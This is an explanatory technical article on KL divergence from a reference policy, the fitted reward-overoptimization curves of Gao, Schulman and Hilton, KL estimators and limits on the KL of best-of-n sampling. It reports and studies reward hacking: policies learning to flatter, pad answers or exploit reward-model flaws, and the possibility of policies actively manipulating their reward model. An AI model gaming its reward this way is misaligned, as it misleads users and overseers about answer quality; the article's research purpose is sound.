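# Upper limits on KL divergence from the reference policy, and what they mean for forecasts of reward overoptimization

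## What is KL divergence from the reference policy?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers who train language models use it to measure how far training has moved a model from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) fitted curves of a model's true quality against KL divergence, using experiments in which quality first rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Anyone who wants to forecast a very long training run from these curves needs to know how large the divergence can get.

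### A model, a question and a score

A language model asked "Why is the sky blue?" writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it writes gives the probability of the whole answer. For a given prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs, which the literature calls a policy. The reference policy is the fixed model from which optimization starts. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it was a GPT-3 model that had already been trained to imitate answers written by people.

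To improve the answers further, developers need a way to score them. Asking people to judge every answer during training would cost too much, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model's score is called the proxy reward. The gold reward is what developers actually want, such as a clear and correct account of how air scatters light, and nobody optimizes it directly. To make it measurable, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, so they could measure both the proxy and the gold reward of any answer.

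The two common ways to optimize against the proxy are best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The procedure is a new policy, even though the network is unchanged, because it returns high-scoring answers more often than the reference policy does. Reinforcement learning updates the network repeatedly. In each round, the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more probable.

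Optimization moves probability towards answers with a high proxy reward. Early on, these tend to be better answers. Later, they may merely score well because they are long, sound confident, or open by praising the question. Overoptimization is when the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model earns higher proxy scores on new prompts too, and the problem is what the proxy measures.

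### The definition, worked for two answers

Write π for the optimized policy, π₀ for the reference policy and y for a complete output. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), summed over all outputs y.

KL divergence from the reference policy is the average, over many outputs drawn from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. KL is zero when the two policies assign every output the same probability and positive otherwise.

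Suppose the model can give only two answers about the sky: A, a plain explanation, and B, the same explanation preceded by some flattery. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After some training against a reward model that scores flattery higher, each has probability 0.5. Answer A contributes 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) = −0.294, answer B contributes 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.805, and the KL is their sum, 0.511 nats. The KL is never negative, although the log ratio for a single output can be. If training continues until the model always gives B, the KL reaches log(1/0.1) = 2.303 nats, the highest value possible for any policy over these two answers.

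KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. With the reference first, the half-trained model's divergence is 0.368 nats instead of 0.511, and the divergence grows without limit as the model's probability of A approaches zero. For the model that always gives B, the divergence is therefore infinite with the reference first, compared with 2.303 nats with the optimized policy first. Gao and colleagues put the optimized policy first, and every KL figure from here on uses that order unless otherwise noted.

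Papers don't name the two orders consistently. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses "reverse KL" for the KL with the optimized policy first, while *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses it for the KL with the reference policy first. Some results also use the reference-first order for good reasons. For example, Lambert's *Lecture 10* reports a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the KL on a new task predicts how much a model forgets of its old ones. That KL puts the reference first, so its values can't be placed on the KL axis of the reward curves.

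The KL is infinite if the optimized policy can produce an output to which the reference gives probability zero. In principle this does not happen with language models, because their next-token distributions give every token at least a tiny probability. But common sampling settings cut off the least likely tokens, and the KL between two truncated distributions may be undefined.

### Two identities

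The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the definition splits in two:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π, π₀) − H(π).

The first term is the cross-entropy with the reference, the average surprisal of the optimized policy's outputs. An output's surprisal is −log π₀(y), which grows as the output becomes rarer under the reference. The second term, H(π), is the policy entropy, the average of −log π(y) over the policy's own outputs. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same output and large for one that spreads its probability over many. For the half-trained model above, answer A has surprisal 0.105 and answer B has 2.303. Their average is 1.204 and the policy entropy is log 2 = 0.693, so the KL divergence is again 0.511 nats.

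The RLHF Book's *Q&A 2* gives the usual interpretation of KL in terms of codes. Entropy is the shortest average length at which one can encode a policy's outputs, cross-entropy is the average length with a code built for the reference policy, and KL is the extra length from using the wrong code. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, define KL directly as such an excess. Because KL is cross-entropy minus entropy, it can grow in two ways. A policy can move to outputs that are rarer under the reference, or it can narrow the range of its outputs. Once a policy always gives the same output, it can't narrow any further, and its KL is the surprisal of that output under the reference.

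The other identity, the chain rule, concerns the tokens inside an output. Generation stops at a special end-of-sequence token or at a fixed maximum length, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) sets out, so an output is a sequence of T tokens, where T varies from one output to the next. Both policies build the probability of the sequence as a product, one factor per token. The log ratio for the whole output is therefore the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Now fix the tokens before position t and average the log ratio at t over the optimized policy's next token. The result is, by definition, the KL between the two next-token distributions at that point. Adding up the positions and averaging over outputs gives

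KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y from π of Σₜ KL( π(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π₀(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ).

Tang and Munos state the rule in this form for outputs of random length. The earlier tokens must come from the optimized policy, so the comparison is made on sequences that policy generates. No term can be negative, so each additional token either increases the total or leaves it unchanged.

The terms can be very unequal. Suppose the flattering answer and the plain one differ from the first token on, and the trained model and the reference continue identically once that token is fixed. Then the whole 0.511 nats comes from the first position. At the other extreme, every token contributes. If each position contributes at most δ, then T tokens contribute at most T × δ, a bound that grows in proportion to length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this bound for a slightly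 different pair of policies, the one that generates the training samples and the one under training.

### How reported figures mislead

Many reported KL figures are averages per token, while the overoptimization curves use KL per output. An average as small as 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over a 200-token answer and 200 nats over 20,000 tokens, a length that a long chain of reasoning may well reach. By comparison, the largest best-of-n experiment by Gao and colleagues, with n = 60,000, lies at about 10 nats.

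Developers have a practical reason to prefer the mean KL per token to the sum. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) points out that a penalty on the summed KL grows in proportion to output length, which can push a model towards short answers, while a penalty on the mean does not. But converting a mean back into a sum reliably requires knowing how the mean was computed. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, each with a summed log ratio of 10 nats. Pooling all 1,100 tokens gives 0.018 nats per token, and multiplying by the average length of 550 recovers the correct 10 nats per output. Averaging within each answer first gives 0.1 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.055, and the same multiplication gives about 30 nats. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction for training losses, where one global token mean only rescales the total, but dividing each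 output by its own length gives the outputs different weights.

A per-token mean also doesn't show which tokens changed. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, on answers to competition mathematics problems. The next-token distribution barely changed at more than 83% of token positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure related to KL that cannot exceed log 2 at any position, so one cannot convert the results into nats of KL. Still, the pattern suggests that a mean of 0.01 nats may often come from roughly one token in a hundred shifting by a whole nat. If so, an answer ten times as long may not contain ten times as many such tokens.

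KL is defined for a single prompt, but researchers report its average over a collection of prompts, as *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) notes. If nine prompts have a KL of 1 nat and a tenth has 91, the average is 10, though no prompt has a KL near 10. An upper limit applies to each prompt separately, so a policy may be close to its limit on a question with only one sensible short answer while the average still looks modest. The order of averaging also matters for the reward curves, which use the square root of KL. In this example, the square root of the average is 3.2, while the average of the square roots is 1.9.

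Finally, nearly all published values for reinforcement learning are estimates. An exact calculation would have to run over every possible output, and there are far too many. Researchers therefore draw outputs from the optimized policy and average some function of the probability ratio. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three such functions, which have become standard under the names he gave them. With r for the reference's probability divided by the policy's:

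- k1 = −log r is the plain log ratio. It is right on average but noisy, and a small sample can give a negative estimate of a quantity that is never negative.
- k2 = ½(log r)² is never negative and much less noisy when the policies are close, but it is biased.
- k3 = (r − 1) − log r is never negative and, in theory, right on average.

Schulman tested three estimators of KL divergence, k1, k2 and k3, on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.4 times for k2 and k3. At a true KL of 0.5, k2 was already 25% too high on average, and k3 looked best on every measure.

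That verdict does not hold for whole outputs at larger KL. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews and drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. The plain estimate k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, applied to whole outputs, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3 does worse because r is enormous for outputs, often negative reviews, that the fine-tuned model rarely writes but the original model wrote often. Their own estimator samples the outputs but computes the KL at each token position exactly, as the chain rule allows, and it gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11. k2 would count an output with a log ratio of 10 nats as 50, so it is useless on whole outputs at the KL values that matter for overoptimization.

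All of these estimates also assume that the samples come from the policy being measured. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for a per-token version of k3, warns that tokens from any other source still produce a plausible non-negative number, but one that no longer estimates KL in either direction. Training systems that reuse answers from a slightly older version of the model can make this error.

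### Why a limit on KL matters for the curves

The fitted curves give gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL, and the formula yields a value for any d, whether or not a policy can reach it. At d = 100, or 10,000 nats, the predicted gold reward would probably be terrible. But the model with two answers can never exceed 2.303 nats, or d = 1.52, so predictions for it beyond that point don't describe any possible policy. Real models have vastly more outputs and much higher limits. A limit below the KL at which a curve turns down rules out the predicted decline, but a limit far above that point does not prevent it. Even a low limit would only cap the KL, which Gao and colleagues are clear is an imperfect measure of optimization: some changes to a policy raise its KL without affecting either reward, and a very small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially while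 adding little KL.

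## What do the fitted reward curves predict at high KL?

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to best-of-n sampling and another to reinforcement learning. In each formula, two coefficients determine the peak KL, where gold reward is highest, and the break-even KL, where gold reward has fallen back to the reference policy's level. Past the break-even point, the predicted gold reward keeps falling without limit in both formulas.

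### The experiment behind the curves

The main experiment used a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and varied the size of the proxy reward model. Each proxy was trained on 90,000 of the synthetic comparisons and tested on the other 10,000. The labels contained no noise, because the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy. They set the penalty on KL from the reference policy to zero, so only PPO itself slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point.

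The gold scores were then shifted so that the reference policy averages zero, and rescaled to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

The curves describe averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n sampling with n = 10 picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it picked a pothole, which scored 0.55. Gold reward on this prompt rose, fell and rose again, which neither formula can reproduce.

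### The two formulas

With d for the square root of the KL, the fitted gold reward R is

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are positive and fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues use d because KL behaves like a squared distance. For a small change to a policy, doubling the change roughly quadruples the KL and so doubles d. There is also a theoretical reason to expect gains at most proportional to d. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a model with normally distributed rewards of standard deviation σ, no policy with a KL of K can gain more than σ√(2K).

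In the best-of-n formula, α is the slope at the start and β sets how quickly the curve bends down. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is instead the predicted gold reward at d = 1, where log d is zero, and the slope at d = 0 is infinite. Gao and colleagues accept that this formula probably fails near the origin. The cap proved by Aouad and colleagues supports this, since it allows a slope of at most √2 when σ = 1. This flaw may not matter much in itself at high KL, but it affected the choice of formula.

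As the proxy reward model grows, β falls smoothly for both methods, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all proxy sizes and vary only β. The trends with the amount of training data were less clean. Policy size made little difference to the KL at which gold reward peaked, although a policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward and gained less than a smaller one.

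### Deriving the peak and the break-even point

For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. It returns to zero when α − βd = 0, at d = α/β. At that point, d is twice as large as at the peak, and KL is four times as large.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gold reward peaks there at β · exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(α/β). This second d is e times the first, so the KL at which the gold reward returns to zero is e² (about 7.4) times the KL at the peak.

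Neither ratio depends on the coefficients. If u is d divided by its value at the peak, and one measures gold reward as a fraction of its peak height, every fitted best-of-n curve becomes u(2 − u) and every fitted reinforcement learning curve becomes u(1 − log u). One can then tabulate all the predictions at once:

| KL, as a multiple of the peak KL | Best-of-n: gold reward, as a multiple of its peak | Reinforcement learning: gold reward, as a multiple of its peak |
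|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 7.4 | −1.95 | 0 |
| 10 | −3.68 | −0.48 |
| 100 | −80 | −13 |

Both curves are flat around the peak. A policy that overshoots the peak KL by a factor of two keeps 83% of the best gain under the best-of-n formula and 92% under the reinforcement learning formula. The steep losses come at much higher KL. At 100 times the peak KL, the best-of-n formula predicts a loss 80 times as large as the best gain. At very high KL, its predicted loss grows in proportion to KL, whereas the reinforcement learning formula's grows more slowly, roughly with √KL · log KL. The rows don't compare the two methods at equal KL, because each has its own peak, and reinforcement learning needs far more KL to reach it.

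The reinforcement learning peak is also much harder to locate. Its position depends exponentially on α/β, so a small error in the coefficients becomes a large error in KL. For example, a fitted α/β of 3 puts the peak KL at e⁴, about 55 nats, and the break-even KL at e⁶, about 403 nats. If the true ratio is 3.3, which is 10% higher, the peak moves to 99 nats and the break-even point to 735. The same 10% error in a best-of-n fit would move both points by 21%. The exponential dependence also magnifies the benefit of a better reward model. With α fixed, cutting β by a quarter raises the ratio from 3 to 4 and multiplies the peak KL by 7.4.

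The caption to the paper's chart of predicted maximum gold scores for best-of-n sampling gives the maximum as α/2β. That expression is the position of the peak on the d axis, whereas its height is α²/4β. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, for example, the peak lies at d = 2 and the gold reward there is 0.6, so the caption's expression would overstate the reward more than threefold. Because α is reward per unit of d and β is reward per unit of d², α/2β cannot be a reward. The published version of 2023 has the same caption. The plotted values may still be correct, but recomputing them requires α²/4β.

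### How far the tests reach

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. But taking 60 times as many samples increased d, the square root of the KL, only from about 2.4 to 3.2, which is 30% beyond the range used to fit the curve. The test therefore supports modest extrapolation but provides no direct evidence about a KL ten times higher.

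The test for reinforcement learning was weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the low-KL part of each run and compared the resulting curve with the rest. The published version adds that they had already seen the entire data set when they chose the formula. The comparison therefore shows that low-KL data can determine the coefficients once one knows which formula suits the whole run, but not that anyone could have picked the formula in advance.

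They also tried formulas with a finite slope at the origin, including d(α − β log(1 + d)), which they rejected because it extrapolated substantially worse. With the same α and β, this formula differs from the accepted one by at most β at any d, so the poor extrapolation must have come from the coefficients. The two formulas bend differently at low KL, so fitting them to the same low-KL data gives different values of α and β, and the gap between the fitted curves widens as d grows. A forecast at high KL can therefore depend on the shape chosen for the curve near zero.

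The other alternative was a power law, d(α − βd^γ), with a third coefficient γ. The best fits gave small values of γ, and the power law approximates the logarithmic formula as γ approaches zero, so Gao and colleagues kept the logarithmic formula, which has fewer coefficients. At γ = 1 the power law is exactly the best-of-n formula. The ratio of its break-even KL to its peak KL is (1 + γ)^(2/γ), which is 4 at γ = 1, 6.7 at γ = 0.1, and approaches e² (about 7.4) as γ approaches zero. Within this family, the ratio is fairly stable, and most of the uncertainty is about where the peak is.

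Proxy reward was harder to fit than gold reward. None of the formulas Gao and colleagues tried fitted it satisfactorily, and when they extended their fits to higher KL, the predictions were systematically too low for both methods. The gap between proxy and gold reward is therefore less predictable than gold reward alone.

The reinforcement learning formula has some support from a different kind of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that learn from preference comparisons without a separate reward model. In place of a gold score, the paper used a win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit in KL. However, a win rate cannot fall below zero, and the formula eventually predicts negative values as KL increases, so it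 must fail somewhere beyond the observed range, however well it fits within it.

### Can the loss be unbounded?

The 2022 version of the paper nevertheless concludes that, in the limit of optimization, the β term results in "an unbounded loss of utility". Gao and colleagues attribute this term mostly to what they call extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn to reward length itself. A policy optimized against it will then eventually write answers far longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps.

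Gao and colleagues have an argument for including such a mechanism. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the gold reward were also normally distributed, the expected gold reward would always rise with the proxy score, even though some of the optimization would be wasted on noise. Gold reward fell in the experiments, so something else must have been at work. It is less clear whether this other effect corresponds to one term of the formula. When a reader of their announcement on the LessWrong forum doubted that different Goodhart effects separate so neatly, Gao and colleagues replied that part of the noise effect can be separated cleanly and that the rest is "a bit blurry".

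The claim of unbounded loss is true of the formulas, since both go to minus infinity as d grows, but it can't be literally true of a language model with a maximum output length. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many outputs, and the gold reward model gives each a finite score. A policy's gold reward is an average of these scores, so it can't be below the lowest one. The KL is also bounded if the reference policy gives every output some probability, because it can't exceed the surprisal of the least likely output under that policy.

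Suppose the model with two answers about the sky gets a gold score of 0.1 for the plain answer and −0.9 for the flattering one. The reference policy gives these answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so its average gold score is zero. Once training has made the model always flatter, its KL is at the maximum of 2.303 nats, its gold reward is −0.9, and optimization can go no further. Larger models have the same kind of endpoint. As n grows, best-of-n sampling converges on the output with the highest proxy score, and its gold reward converges to that output's gold score.

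This reply is correct but gives no useful number by itself. Rescaling the gold scores to a variance of one doesn't rule out very low scores, because the variance weights each output by its probability under the reference policy. An output with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ could have a score near −e⁵⁰ without pushing the variance above one. Finding the actual floor would mean searching for the outputs that the gold reward model scores lowest. The reply also depends on a maximum length, because without one there are infinitely many outputs and there may be no lowest score.

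Gao and colleagues cite a theoretical result for the idea of unbounded loss, and that result has a similar condition. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources, several attributes that a person values, and a proxy that omits at least one of them. If optimization of the proxy converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. The main theorem states that, under certain conditions, for any level of utility, an omitted attribute can have a minimum low enough that optimization ends below that level. The loss is arbitrarily large across a range of possible worlds with different minimums, but in any one world the minimums are fixed, and utility can't fall below its value when every attribute is at its minimum.

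Their own example shows how much the minimum matters. A content recommender trades off advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100, which keeps utility between −20 and 20. If the proxy is the sum of the first two attributes, full optimization brings each of them to about 7.1 and the other two to zero. Utility ends at 14.1, compared with a possible 20, and the loss from omitting two attributes grows no further.

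Showing that a reward curve has a floor is reassuring only if the floor is tolerable, because a bounded loss can still be the worst possible one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which the possible states of the world are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the proxy is highest at the state where human value is lowest. As optimization strengthens, all the probability gathers at that state, so the loss is finite but no policy could do worse.

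### The paper's own warnings

Gao and colleagues dropped the claim of unbounded loss from the version published in 2023 and kept only the discussion of noise. In the 2022 version, they also explicitly warn about long-range forecasts for policies that actively manipulate the proxy. The models in the experiments were too weak to do this, and Gao and colleagues expect that the scaling laws may break down once models are capable of it, so they "advise caution when using these results for extrapolation". In the published version, they omit this advice but still mention that such manipulation might come with abrupt changes that break the trends.

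Because the set of outputs is finite, the formulas must eventually predict too much loss. The warnings are about predicting too little loss, at KL values well short of any limit. A policy that learned to manipulate its reward model could lose gold reward sooner than the curve predicts. The published version adds that the synthetic setup gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The gold model's scores can also differ from what people want. A policy at the fitted peak may therefore already be past the point where people would judge its answers best.

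## How far can best-of-n sampling move from the reference?

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 10 nats for n = 60,000. For any n, it also can't exceed the surprisal of the output that the reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues treated the first bound as the exact KL of their best-of-n policies instead of measuring it, so the horizontal axis of their best-of-n curves is only as accurate as that bound.

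### Deriving the formula

Each possible output has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the share of the reference policy's outputs that have a lower proxy reward. If no output ever repeats and no two outputs have the same proxy reward, each output has its own rank. The rank of a random sample from the reference is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1 throughout that range.

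The KL follows in four steps:

1. The best of n samples ranks below u only if all n samples do, which happens with probability uⁿ.
2. The density of the best sample's rank is the derivative of that probability, n·uⁿ⁻¹.
3. Each rank belongs to exactly one output, so the log ratio of the two policies at an output of rank u is log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) − log 1, or log n + (n−1) log u.
4. KL is the average of this log ratio over the outputs of the best-of-n policy. Integration by parts gives −1/n for the average of log u under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL is log n − (n−1)/n.

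The log ratio is largest at the top of the ranking, where it equals log n, so best-of-n sampling never makes an output more than n times as probable as under the reference. The best sample usually falls slightly short of the top, so the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, is (n−1)/n nats below log n, or almost exactly one nat below when n is large. Hilton and Gao (2022), in OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's Law*, point out that log n would be a natural first guess for the divergence, since keeping the best of n samples is much like drawing from the top 1/n of the distribution.

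If a reward model never gives two answers the same score, the KL depends only on n. A model that ranks answers well therefore produces the same KL as one that ranks them at random.

### The cost of a nat in samples

| Samples n | KL in nats | d, the square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.58 |
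| 1 billion | 19.7 | 4.44 |

For large n the KL is close to log n − 1, so reaching a KL of K takes about exp(K + 1) samples. Each extra nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7. Reaching 20 nats takes about 1.3 billion samples, and reaching 30 nats takes about 3 × 10¹³. If each answer has 200 tokens, reaching 30 nats takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens for a single prompt. Hilton and Gao conclude from this logarithmic growth that best-of-n sampling is suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

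The fitted curves use d, the square root of the KL, which grows even more slowly with the number of samples. Going from 60,000 samples to a billion raises d by only 40%. On a fitted best-of-n curve, the break-even KL is four times the peak KL, so a curve that peaks at 5 nats, or about 400 samples, would not return to zero until 20 nats.

### From an equality to an upper bound

For several years researchers treated the formula as an equality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to calculate KL values of 1.2 to 5.2 nats for ten best-of-n policies with n between 8 and 512. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) listed 3.17 nats for a best-of-64 policy in the same column as values estimated from 2,000 sampled texts. Hilton and Gao also give the formula as exact, provided that the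 distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has positive probability.

Taken literally, that condition excludes every language model with a maximum output length, because such a model has finitely many outputs and their probabilities must add up to one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound for such models.

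The proof still uses ranks, but it gives each output an interval of ranks as wide as the output's probability under the reference. If the interval runs from a to b, best-of-n sampling returns that output with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ rises across the interval, so the formula includes a shift from the lower end to the upper end, even though both ends are the same output. For example, choosing the "best" of five identical copies of "Paris" selects nothing, but the formula still includes it as selection. For each output, the excess is bⁿ − aⁿ times the KL between the rising density and a flat one on that interval. This excess can't be negative, so the true KL is never above the formula's value, either for a single prompt or averaged over prompts.

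Beirami and colleagues illustrate the error with a model that has two equally likely outputs and a reward that prefers one of them. Best-of-n sampling returns the worse output only if all n samples are that output, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The KL is therefore log 2 minus the entropy of a coin flip that lands heads with probability 2⁻ⁿ. This is 0.46 nats at n = 4, where the formula gives 0.64, and 0.685 nats at n = 10, where the formula gives 1.40. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats, but the true KL stays below log 2 (about 0.693 nats) for any n.

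*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same bound from random numbers with an exponential distribution. The KL divergence between the distribution of the largest of n such numbers and that of a single one is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. The same increasing function converts a single number into the reward of a reference sample and the largest of n numbers into the reward of the best of n samples. A second step, which may be random, converts rewards into outputs. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same conversion to two distributions can't increase the KL between them, so the KL between best-of-n sampling and the reference is at most log n − (n−1)/n.

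This argument allows infinitely many outputs and lets different outputs have the same reward, whereas Beirami and colleagues assume that each output has a unique reward. Mroueh also shows that for the equality to hold, there must be infinitely many outputs, each with its own reward, and the rewards must have a continuous and strictly increasing distribution function. His bound on the KL divergence with the reference as the first argument is n − 1 − log n, which is about 59 nats for n = 64, compared with 3.2 nats when the optimized policy is the first argument.

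All of these results measure KL from the distribution that supplies the samples. Stiennon and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely, so the formula bounds the KL from the model at that temperature. The KL from the same model at a temperature of 1 could be higher than the formula allows, because lowering the temperature also changes the distribution.

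### Where the KL levels off

As n grows, best-of-n sampling converges on the output with the highest proxy reward, so its KL divergence from the reference rises towards that output's surprisal under the reference. The KL never falls as n increases, because extra samples always move probability towards higher-ranked outputs, where the ratio of best-of-n probability to reference probability is already greater. Other policies may be able to reach a higher KL, because the highest-scoring output need not be the reference's least likely one.

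In the earlier example, the model has two possible answers about the sky and gives the flattering one with probability 0.1. If the reward model scores that answer higher, best-of-n sampling with n = 10 returns it 65% of the time and has a KL of 0.89 nats. With n = 64, it returns the flattering answer 99.9% of the time and has a KL of 2.29 nats. This is just below the limit of 2.30, whereas the formula gives 3.17.

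The KL divergence starts to level off when n is about 1/p, where p is the probability that the reference policy produces the highest-scoring output. If that output is rare, 1/p samples have about a 63% chance of including it at least once, and 3/p samples have about a 95% chance. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) also gives 1/p as the threshold n must exceed to draw the best output with high probability.

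Beirami and colleagues plotted the transition for models with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally likely outputs. In each case the KL levels off when n is close to the number of outputs. For 10,000 outputs, where the limit is log 10,000 = 9.21 nats, their expression for the best-of-n probabilities gives these values:

| Samples n | True KL in nats | Formula in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 5.91 |
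| 10,000 | 8.17 | 8.21 |
| 30,000 | 9.00 | 9.31 |
| 100,000 | 9.21 | 10.51 |
| 1 million | 9.21 | 12.82 |

The formula is still accurate to within 0.04 nats when the number of samples, n, equals the number of possible outputs. It fails soon after that, and its error then grows by one nat every time n grows by a factor of 2.7.

The KL can level off and then rise again as n grows. In another example, Beirami and colleagues give the best of five outputs a probability of one in 10,000 and divide the rest equally among the other four. At n = 100 the KL is about 1.4 nats, close to the log 4 it would be if the rare output did not exist, while the formula gives 3.6. Around n = 10,000 the rare output starts to appear, and the KL rises towards 9.2. They also construct a model with 200 outputs in which the three best have probabilities of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. Its KL levels off near 2.3 nats, rises again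 at around 1,000 samples, levels off near 6.9, and rises again at around 100,000 samples to reach 11.5.

They chose these cases because the formula does badly on them, but the pattern could matter for overoptimization. If a rare output exploits a flaw in the reward model, best-of-n sampling may appear to settle on a good answer over a wide range of n, then switch to the bad one as n grows. The riddle on which Gao and colleagues saw gold reward rise, fall and rise again looks like a mild case of this.

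### Long answers, short answers and refusals

Whether the formula is accurate for a real model depends on how often samples repeat. Beirami and colleagues bound its error with the Rényi entropy of order 2,

H₂ = −log Σ π₀(y)², summed over all outputs y.

The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that two independent samples from the reference are identical. The formula exceeds the true KL by at most

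2n(n−1) · exp(−H₂),

which is four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n samples.

This error is tiny for long open-ended answers. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and H₂ is 50 nats, or a quarter of a nat per token. At n = 60,000, the error is then at most about 10⁻¹² nats. If H₂ were only 25 nats, the error would still be below 0.1 nats. H₂ is probably well above 25 nats for a request for an essay or a detailed plan, unless the model tends to give one stock reply.

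Short factual answers are at the other extreme. If the reference policy answers "The capital of France is Paris." with probability 0.8 and the reward model ranks that sentence highest, the KL cannot exceed log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 nats. The KL is already 0.21 at n = 4, where the formula gives 0.64, and at n = 1,000 the formula is too high by a factor of more than 25. The limit depends on the probability of the preferred sentence, not on how many facts are in dispute, so it would be higher if the reward model preferred an unusual wording.

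Beirami and colleagues checked this with the 9-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2. Their four prompts asked the model to name the capital of France, turn a statement about tomorrow's rain into a yes/no question, explain what a computer motherboard does, and give three tips for staying healthy. For the two prompts whose answers varied least, including the one about France, the formula was already loose at about 20 samples. They found similar trends when they rewarded short answers instead. They also tested translation, with inputs ranging from "I want to buy bread" to the abstract of their own paper.

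The evidence is thin, since the paper describes its four prompts as cherry-picked. Its main reward was the log-probability of the answer under Gemma, so the highest-scoring output was the model's most likely one. No other reward would give a lower limit. An ordinary reward model might well prefer a less likely answer, and the KL would then level off at a larger n.

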